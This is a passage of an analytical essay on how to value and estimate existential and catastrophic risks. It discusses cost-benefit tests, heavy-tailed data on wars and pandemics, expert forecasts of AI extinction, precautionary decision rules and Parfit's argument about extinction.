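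The conclusion would not follow even if the premise were correct. Banning cars would save nearly 40,000 lives a year, but it would also stop most Americans from getting to work, and cheaper measures could save many of the same lives. A large risk is a reason to look for remedies, but the choice of which to pay for depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

The danger that causes more deaths may not be the one that deserves more money. Suppose that one danger causes 300,000 expected deaths a year and nobody knows how to reduce it, while another causes 400 and a 10-million-dollar change to phone software would prevent a quarter of them. The money should go to the software change. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, that the right amount to spend on a risk that nothing can reduce is zero, however terrible the risk. A risk may also deserve little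 money because a cheap measure could eliminate it.

### Shulman and Thornley's test

Governments already compare safety measures by what they achieve per dollar. This requires a money value for preventing a death, and American agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars. This is not the amount anyone would accept to die. The agencies mostly infer the figure from how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs.

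Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures for the 2020s and 2030s. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. It also includes taking American missiles off high alert and funding research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

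They then work out what that reduction is worth to Americans:

1. A 0.1-point lower risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life in 2021 was 7 million dollars. At that price the lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
3. Agencies discount later benefits. If the government pays all the costs now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to 1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or 646 billion dollars.

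The package passes, since 646 billion is more than 400 billion. Most of these assumptions are cautious. The department's main value for a statistical life was 11.8 million dollars, and agencies often use a discount rate of 3 per cent. The test also leaves out any benefit to foreigners, or to people who would survive a smaller disaster because of the same measures.

This result, however, depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction in risk. The benefit is proportional to the reduction, so on the cautious assumptions the package is not worthwhile if the reduction is less than about 0.06 points. With the higher value of life and the 3 per cent rate, that threshold falls to about 0.025 points.

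Shulman and Thornley base the 0.1-point figure on a thought experiment rather than a model or data. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds, each consistent with what people now know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If Ord is right, the bar is low, because a catastrophe would occur in about 18 of every thousand worlds and the package would have to prevent only one of them. If the risk is ten times lower, fewer than two worlds in a thousand would have a catastrophe, and the package would have to prevent more than half of these. A tenfold lower probability therefore weakens the claim that the bar is low, as well as the comparison with road deaths.

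The package also combines very different measures. Of the 320 billion dollars that Shulman and Thornley itemise before rounding up, about 300 billion goes to preventing pandemics and at most 10 billion to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures. The package as a whole could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the pandemic spending would fail on its own.

But the pandemic measures can be defended without any estimate of an unprecedented event. One study estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year. If the measures lowered that chance to 0.8 per cent, they would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, slightly more than they cost. This is the strongest part of Shulman and Thornley's case because both the loss and the frequency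 come from experience, although there have been very few such pandemics.

At 400 billion dollars for 181,500 American lives, the package costs about 2.2 million dollars per life before discounting. A road-safety measure that saved lives for less would be a better purchase. If foreign lives count equally, the package saves at least 5 million people in expectation, at no more than 80,000 dollars each. Charities that distribute mosquito nets and malaria drugs are commonly estimated to prevent a death for around 5,000 dollars. These charities could not spend 400 billion dollars at that price, but they look like a better use of the first few billion, unless one gives weight to the future generations that a catastrophe might prevent from existing.

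### Posner's inverse calculation

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner tried to avoid estimating the probability of a disaster by dividing what the government spent each year on preventing it by the loss it would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss. If the true probability is clearly higher, he argued, the government is spending too little.

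Posner estimated the loss from a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at 1 quadrillion dollars, counting each life at 7 million dollars and adding other harms. The government was spending about 2 billion dollars a year on preventing such an attack. Dividing that spending by the loss gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 500,000, but Posner thought the true probability was much higher.

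Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that Posner had counted only direct spending on biodefence. Intelligence agencies, the armed forces and ordinary medical research also protect people from such an attack, and the magazine guessed that the full effort implied a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The objection is fair, but the guess goes too high. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, a probability of 1 in 1,000 would imply spending $1 trillion a year, more than the entire American defence budget at the time.

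Parson identifies a deeper problem, which is that the calculation leaves out how much additional spending would reduce the risk. Let *P* be the probability of the disaster and *L* the loss, and suppose that each 1 per cent increase in spending lowers *P* by *a* per cent. The best amount to spend is then *a* × *P* × *L*. Posner's rule omits *a*, so it gives the right amount only if *a* is 1. Suppose the probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, which is fifty times the probability implied by applying Posner's rule to the government's spending of 2 billion dollars. If *a* were 0.02, the government would already be spending the right amount.

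Parson finds the argument most persuasive for asteroid strikes, whose frequency astronomers can estimate from craters and tracked objects. Posner put American spending at about 4 million dollars a year and the loss from a strike that killed 1.5 billion people at 3 quadrillion dollars, which implied a probability of about 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times as high. A gap that wide allows for large errors in every other number, and there is an obvious way to spend the money, on telescopes and spacecraft.

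### Economists' case for and against the method

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies the value of a statistical life to AI. At 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in about a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

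Jones treats these inputs as uncertain, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income but was zero in a third of the runs. Spending is worth starting only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of expected lives. Jones's approximation is that it buys about three dollars' worth in the main case. If the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it buys only 30 cents' worth, and the best amount to spend is zero. The 8.1 per cent average therefore depends on the range of risks he chose to simulate as much as on any fact about AI.

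Chevalier (2025) discusses Jones's study in *Existential AI risk*. She accepts that society should invest much more in reducing the risk but doubts that the value of a statistical life fits extinction. Economists derive that value from choices about small, separate risks, and using it here assumes that the loss of everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. She looks instead at what governments have spent to prevent asteroid strikes, an amount that has grown considerably since Posner wrote. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid to demonstrate that this was possible.

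Chevalier estimates that about 3 billion dollars of American spending lowered the risk of a devastating asteroid strike on the country by 1.2 in 100,000 over a decade. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives, at roughly 750,000 dollars each. Jones's method would support spending ten times as much per life, so if further spending works as well, the government is missing a chance to save lives cheaply. Chevalier suggests that this may be because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or because they find such small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, since only 9 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not defend against asteroids.

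Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 shows that the method can break down when losses grow faster than their probability shrinks. The expected loss can then be unlimited, which seems to imply that people should pay almost anything to avoid it. According to Econlib, William Nordhaus replied that the world would then be willing to pay 10 trillion dollars to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. That would value the world at about 10 billion times its yearly output. Nordhaus's example is a good reason to reject unlimited losses, but the arguments made by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley don't depend on them.

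Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found a problem that does apply to both studies. Governments usually assess dangers one at a time, but as the American Economic Association explains in its summary of their work, each possible catastrophe affects which other risks are worth taking. Applying Jones's method separately to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and several other dangers could lead to recommended spending that exceeds a country's whole income. Governments would have to give up some measures that pass the test alone in favor of others.

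*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (Tseng, Chen and Hwang, 2025) reports a more general objection by Luke Kemp and colleagues, who consider expected-value calculations insufficient for climate catastrophes because the uncertainty is so deep. Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, defends such calculations in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He grants that nobody can specify these probabilities as an insurer would, but argues that without cost-benefit analysis governments would lose a disciplined way to consider the scale of the loss. Leigh has the stronger argument, provided that officials publish the inputs as well as the answer, because a government that refuses to calculate still sets a budget that favours some lives over others.

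Even a government that trusted the calculation might spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to other countries. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would lose by paying for it alone, since the benefit to Americans is only $646 billion on the cautious assumptions. A group of countries could share the cost and all gain. Countries have shared the cost of asteroid defence only to a limited extent. According to Chevalier, the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it, and Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States.

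## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

An insurer can estimate next year's car crashes from last year's, because an ordinary year contains nearly every kind of crash that matters. Records of wars and epidemics are much less helpful, because a few huge events account for most of the deaths, and even a long record may not include such an event.

### Heavy tails

Heights follow a bell curve, so heights far from the average are rare, and even the most extreme are not very far from it. Phillips-Robins (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that 95 per cent of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and nobody on record has reached 9 feet. By contrast, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the expected largest rise would be about 16 per cent.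 A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are common enough to make up much of the total.

The essay *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* describes one way the difference arises. Adding many independent influences tends to produce a bell curve, while multiplying them produces a log-normal distribution, which can have a much heavier tail. The size of an epidemic depends on multiplication because each generation of cases is a multiple of the one before.

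The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If *m* is the size of the smallest event counted, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The exponent *a* measures how quickly large events become rare, so a lower *a* means a heavier tail. When *a* is above 1, the top fraction *q* of events by size accounts for a share *q*^(1 − 1/*a*) of the total. The table uses an *m* of 1,000 deaths.

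| Exponent *a* | How much rarer events ten times as large are | Average deaths per event | Share of all deaths in the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 2,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 11,000 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | infinite | not defined |

The average is infinite when *a* is 1 or below. Each tenfold increase in size then makes events at most ten times as rare, so each step up in size adds at least as many expected deaths as the step before, and the total grows without bound. In reality, an event can't kill more people than exist, so the average is finite. But when *a* is below 1, the average depends mostly on events close to that limit, which nobody has observed.

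Even when the true average is finite, the average from a short record is usually too low. In a record of 100 events with an exponent of 1.1, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that none belongs to the largest 1 per cent, and the recorded average will then be about 3,800 deaths instead of 11,000. If the record does contain one such event, it will probably be one of the smaller ones. Events in the top 1 per cent kill about 724,000 people on average, but half of them kill fewer than 124,000. A record with one event of 124,000 deaths and 99 ordinary ones would have an average of about 5,000, still less than half the true figure. A few records would contain a far larger event and overshoot, so the errors cancel out over many records, but humanity has only one record to use.

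### Wars

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled every death toll to today's population. The tail of the resulting distribution was so heavy that the average looked infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by transforming the data. If *H* is the world's population and *L* the smallest toll, they replaced each toll *Y* with *L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)). This hardly changes the figure for a war that kills a small share of humanity, but the result goes to infinity as *Y* approaches *H*. They could then fit a distribution with no upper limit and convert the result back into deaths. They found that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the exponent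 for the transformed data between 0.4 and 0.7.

Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. To test the effect of this uncertainty, they repeatedly drew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and the exponent barely changed. They also report that their conclusions would hold if a third of the data were missing. Such errors have a limited effect because the exponent depends on how tolls are spread across several orders of magnitude.

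Wars between states give a similar result. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars since 1823 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. This exponent corresponds to *a* + 1 in the formula above, so *a* is about 0.53.

These findings bear on whether war is in decline. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others see the decades since 1945, with no war between great powers, as part of a long fall in violence. But as Aaron Clauset explains in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), heavy-tailed processes produce long quiet spells that look like a trend even when nothing has changed. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend over the past 500 years in how often large wars begin. The risk could still be falling, since large wars are so rare that a real decline would take a long time to detect. In 2018 Clauset estimated that the present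 peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics could confirm a decline.

The estimated chance of a war that kills 5 billion people depends heavily on the exponent used to extend the curve. With an exponent of 0.53, about one in 1,260 wars above Clauset's threshold would be that large, or one every 5,000 years if a war above the threshold starts every four years. At 0.46, the bottom of the stated margin of error, the figure is one war in 490, and at 0.60, the top, it is one in 3,200. At 0.7, the top of the range in Taleb's book, it is one in 12,400. The calculation also assumes that the same curve holds for wars about 300 times deadlier than the Second World War, the deadliest in the data, which caused roughly 17 million battle deaths.

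Extending a power law fitted to smaller wars may exaggerate the risk of the largest ones. Yearly war deaths as a share of world population seem to follow a power law over only part of their range, and the very worst years seem to be rarer than that power law predicts. This makes sense if states run out of soldiers and money, or surrender, long before everyone is dead.

Extrapolating from past events can also underestimate the risk. Statisticians call events "dragon kings" when they are far larger than the rest of a distribution would suggest because a different mechanism produces them. A famine caused by soot in the stratosphere would be one. No past war caused such a famine, so no curve fitted to past wars can include it. Underestimation seems the more serious problem for anyone worried about technology, since they fear something new. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about AI in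 *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems rather than the future ones people fear.

### Epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For the 182 with usable death tolls, they calculated intensity as the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. The intensities had a heavy tail with an exponent of 0.71.

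By one estimate, based on how often new epidemics appeared between 2000 and 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 880 years. One as intense as COVID-19 would occur about once in 129 years, which gives someone who lives to a hundred a 54 per cent chance of experiencing one. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur about once in 290 years.

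The study as first published estimated that a 1918-scale epidemic recurs every 400 years on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. The *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled the estimate, to a value far outside that interval. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the method is right. For very rare events, a mistake in the method can easily be the larger source of error.

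The data stop in 1945 because Marani and colleagues wanted epidemics that had run their course without vaccines or effective treatments. That makes the curve cleaner but less relevant to a world with modern medicine. The data also include no epidemics caused by engineered pathogens, whose frequency depends on what people choose to do.

### Near-misses and missing observers

There has been no nuclear war between two nuclear powers, but there have been close calls. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, although witnesses disagreed about how close the captain came to firing. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American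 missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

Near-misses show how a war could start, but not how likely one is. Petrov's alarm would have led to war only if he had reported it as genuine, his superiors had believed him, and the leadership had launched. The chance of war was 12.5 per cent if each step had an even chance of happening, but 0.1 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance. The historical record does not establish which figure is closer, and a false alarm that somebody caught is also some evidence that the checks work. Martin Hellman's estimates of the yearly risk of war, which differ by a factor of 25, depend on judgements of this kind.

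The years without a nuclear war are evidence too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the yearly chance of war had been 4 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 4 per cent. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, it would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against very high risks, but only weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or a tenth of that.

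Extinction is also hard to estimate because nobody would be left to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each faced a 0.01 per cent risk, about 461 of the first group and 992 of the second would survive 77 years. Historians in every surviving civilisation would find that their own had never died out, whether its risk was high or low.

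A historian could still reason that most survivors, 992 of 1,453, live in the safer worlds, which would raise the chance of living in one from 50 to 68 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. The problem is much smaller for disasters short of extinction, since a war that killed half of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. Researchers can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon.

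Humanity has survived for more than 200,000 years, which suggests that natural causes of extinction are rare, even after some allowance for the fact that we could not have observed our own extinction. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty of those years, and capable AI for only the past few.

### The forecasting tournament

When an event has no historical record, the alternative is to ask people to estimate its probability. The most careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about short-run events such as elections. They gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and they could win prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. Because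 no one could receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or less.

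The superforecasters were less alarmed about biology as well. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 0.8 per cent. Toby Ord's estimate of 3 per cent for engineered pandemics is nearly four times as high, even though it covers only existential catastrophes.

In a study that Lohn (2026) cites in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a group concerned about AI gave a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a group of sceptics gave 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a different study, months of discussion between two opposing sides changed neither side's view much.

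By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This result gives no reason to prefer one group's view of extinction. Even a clear winner would not have settled the matter, since skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to the rest of the century. The tournament's designers had foreseen this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and there are few good short-run signs of long-run outcomes.

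### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory, but no such theory exists for AI extinction. Asteroids are the exception among existential risks, since astronomers can estimate how often they strike, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust an impact would raise.

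That leaves judgement, which is usually checked by looking at a forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for very small probabilities. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even if the truth is one in a million. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and those events hardly ever happen, so the second forecaster's mistake barely affects their score in any scoring system. If they forecast events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 per cent confidence that the first was better using a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors heavily, and about a trillion using the other common method, the Brier score.

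The same logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters or safety researchers. They conclude that a government should not restrict what people do with AI based on such estimates, because it could not justify the restriction to reasonable people who reject them.

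Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records is convincing, and it applies equally to the percentages from the Delphi survey of AI experts. Their conclusion about policy is weaker, because showing that a 3 per cent estimate is unreliable does not show that the true figure is lower. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader suggested that governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high.

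Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker still has to choose under "deep uncertainty", and that doing nothing is also a bet. He is replying to some theorists who hold that no probability exists in such cases, so cost-benefit analysis cannot begin. Someone who claims that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but who takes the subway, is acting as if that chance were small.

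This is right, but a decision shows only whether somebody treats a probability as above or below a break-even point. Suppose that one safety measure is worth taking if the risk of extinction from AI this century is above 0.01 per cent, and another only if it is above 1 per cent. The 250-fold difference between the concerned group's estimate and the sceptics' does not affect the case for the first measure, since even the sceptics' 0.1 per cent is high enough. It does determine whether the second measure is worth taking, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies there in full.

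Lohn proposes that experts report their ignorance separately. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which he calls the *belief*, and at most 4/6, which he calls the *plausibility*. Someone who had to give a single number might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

Lohn applies this to the estimate of 25 per cent for AI. It could come from an expert who has strong evidence and is 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain of safety, or from one who is 0.1 per cent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certain of safety and ignorant about the remaining 99.6 per cent, since 0.1 is a quarter of the combined 0.4. New research should change the first expert's estimate little but could move the second's almost anywhere, which is a reason to fund the research.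 Lohn's method offers no guidance on what a government should do in the meantime. Breakthrough Journal suggests looking at the specific ways a catastrophe could happen, which may at least show where to intervene.

### Rules for acting without trusted probabilities

Some economists and legal scholars have looked for rules that depend less on the probability. Weitzman's dismal theorem, which he developed with climate change in mind, shows that the expected loss can be unlimited, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may not be enough. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 90 per cent chance of causing between 2 and 5°C of warming, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more. Nobody knows whether the uncertainty follows a bell curve, which would make warming above 6°C very unlikely, or has a heavy tail, which would mean a more than 1 per cent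 chance of warming above 10°C.

Economists also assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. Suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before, but makes a dollar worth a hundred times as much. Each further fall then adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, so the total has no limit. A society that followed this calculation would impoverish itself by spending nearly all its income on prevention.

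Since extinction is the worst possible outcome, an analyst can set a lower limit on consumption or welfare, but the result then depends on where that limit is set. In the example, lowering it by one step makes the result about ten times as large. William Nordhaus, whose asteroid example showed how absurd an unlimited loss would be, also stressed that the theorem holds only for particular combinations of heavy tails and aversion to loss. The theorem is more useful as a warning about certain models than as a guide to spending.

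Maximin doesn't use probabilities. A decision-maker compares the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug. Yet even if the hidden danger would harm 5 million people, the expected number harmed is only 50.

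Defenders of maximin can object that the drug example doesn't meet their conditions for using the rule. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it reasonable only where people have little basis for judging probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with intolerable outcomes. The regulator knows the probability, and thousands of lives are not a small gain. But the conditions that exclude the drug example also make the rule irrelevant to most decisions. In a pandemic, for instance, no available policy rules out the worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

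The precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids any action that might cause serious harm until somebody shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it forbids every option. Research on dangerous viruses could start a pandemic, but banning the research could leave the world without a vaccine for the next one. Missile defence might provoke an enemy to build more missiles, but a city might be lost without it. People who find the principle helpful are usually considering only one of the risks.

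In 2007 Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. In its modest form, regulators count the full expected loss from even a very unlikely catastrophe, including the social breakdown that might follow the deaths. In a stronger form, they pay extra for a margin of safety, as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. They would try to eliminate the worst case only where nobody can assign probabilities, and they would still have to consider the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates.

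This is the most sensible of the rules, largely because it makes the comparisons that the others leave out. It can still go wrong when catastrophes are easy to imagine. A government that paid 1 per cent of national income to insure against each of a hundred speculative disasters would have nothing left for schools or hospitals. Ignoring any danger below some level of probability would avoid this, but it requires the estimates that were in doubt. It also makes the answer depend on how officials classify dangers. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 a year, they would ignore ten separate pathogens that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If they listed the same ten as one danger called "engineered pandemics", the chance would be about 1 in 2,000, and they would have to act.

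## Whether a loss without recovery is different in kind

Sunstein's principle treats a catastrophe as a very large loss, which regulators can weigh against other losses. Many people who study existential risk think that a loss from which humanity could never recover is different in kind. Their practical reason is that people improve safety by learning from failures, and nobody could learn from a final one. Their moral reason is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Somebody who cares only about people alive today can accept the practical reason and reject the moral one.

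### Learning from failure

Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that this kind of trial and error cannot work for existential risks. Precautions have to work the first time, and people have to design them without having seen such a failure.

This is true but easy to exaggerate, since people can also learn from smaller failures and from warnings. Taiwan prepared for COVID-19 using what it had learned from SARS, and governments restricted CFCs when the ozone hole appeared, long before the damage became severe worldwide. But such lessons help only if the small failure resembles the large one. The dispute over nuclear winter has lasted for decades partly because no one has observed how burning a hundred modern cities would affect the climate.

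A catastrophe might also be final without killing everyone. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. The Black Death killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europeans, but it struck before the rapid scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, so it is weak evidence about whether that progress would survive a similar shock. The world wars and the 1918 influenza came later, but each killed roughly 5 per cent of humanity or less. Historians disagree about what caused the progress, so nobody can be confident that it would resume. Research also depends on skills that scientists pass on in person, and a disaster in the few regions where most of them work could halt research for decades. During that time, another disaster could strike or a tyranny could take hold.

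Beckstead guesses that civilisation would probably recover from such a disaster. The risk that it would fail to recover still matters a great deal, because he thinks these disasters are much more likely than extinction, except perhaps in the case of AI. If they are a hundred times as likely, and civilisation fails to recover from one in a hundred, they threaten the long-term future as much as extinction does.

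### Parfit's comparison

The moral argument comes mainly from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people rank these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. With today's population of about 8 billion, that war would kill 7.92 billion people, and total war would kill only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild, and nearly all of civilisation's history might still be ahead.

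In 2013, Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save an expected 10^16 / 10^8, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because people might also settle other planets.

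Reasoning like this is the main support for longtermism, the view that what people do today matters most for its effects on the far future. A longtermist can think that a tiny reduction in existential risk matters more than curing a disease that kills people now.

### How people judge extinction

Parfit's guess about public opinion was untested until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) published *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They lowered his 99 per cent death toll to 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible, and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference was greater. The table shows how many agreed with Parfit that the difference between 80 and 100 per cent is greater than the difference between 0 and 80.

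| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
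| Kills people, and any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed correctly that most people would disagree with him: without a prompt, fewer than one in four members of the public agreed. More did so when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which suggests that sympathy for the dying usually draws attention to the deaths of the first 80 per cent. In the American sample, however, the increase for sterilisation could be due to chance. Reminding people that humanity could still have a long future after an 80 per cent catastrophe, but would have none after extinction, roughly doubled agreement, so many people seem not to think about the long term unless somebody mentions it.

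The largest change came when participants read that humanity would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. That wording nearly supplies the answer, because this future follows even if a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people and is lost only if everyone dies. Perhaps more surprisingly, about a quarter of the British and a third of the American participants still disagreed with Parfit.

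People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to share Parfit's view, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that more of the public might come to share it after careful thought. This is weak evidence because people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways.

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they do not make preventing it their first priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad. The median American put its chance at 5 per cent, but said that the chance would have to be 30 per cent for prevention to become society's highest priority. Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight problems, ahead of car crashes, which came last, but behind healthcare,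 poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with examples of unlikely disasters that were worth preventing. The training did not change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk to 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among untrained participants.

The case for ranking extinction far above other catastrophes depends on giving future people a weight that, according to surveys, most of the public does not give them unprompted. Surveys cannot show whether Parfit was right.

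### People who never exist

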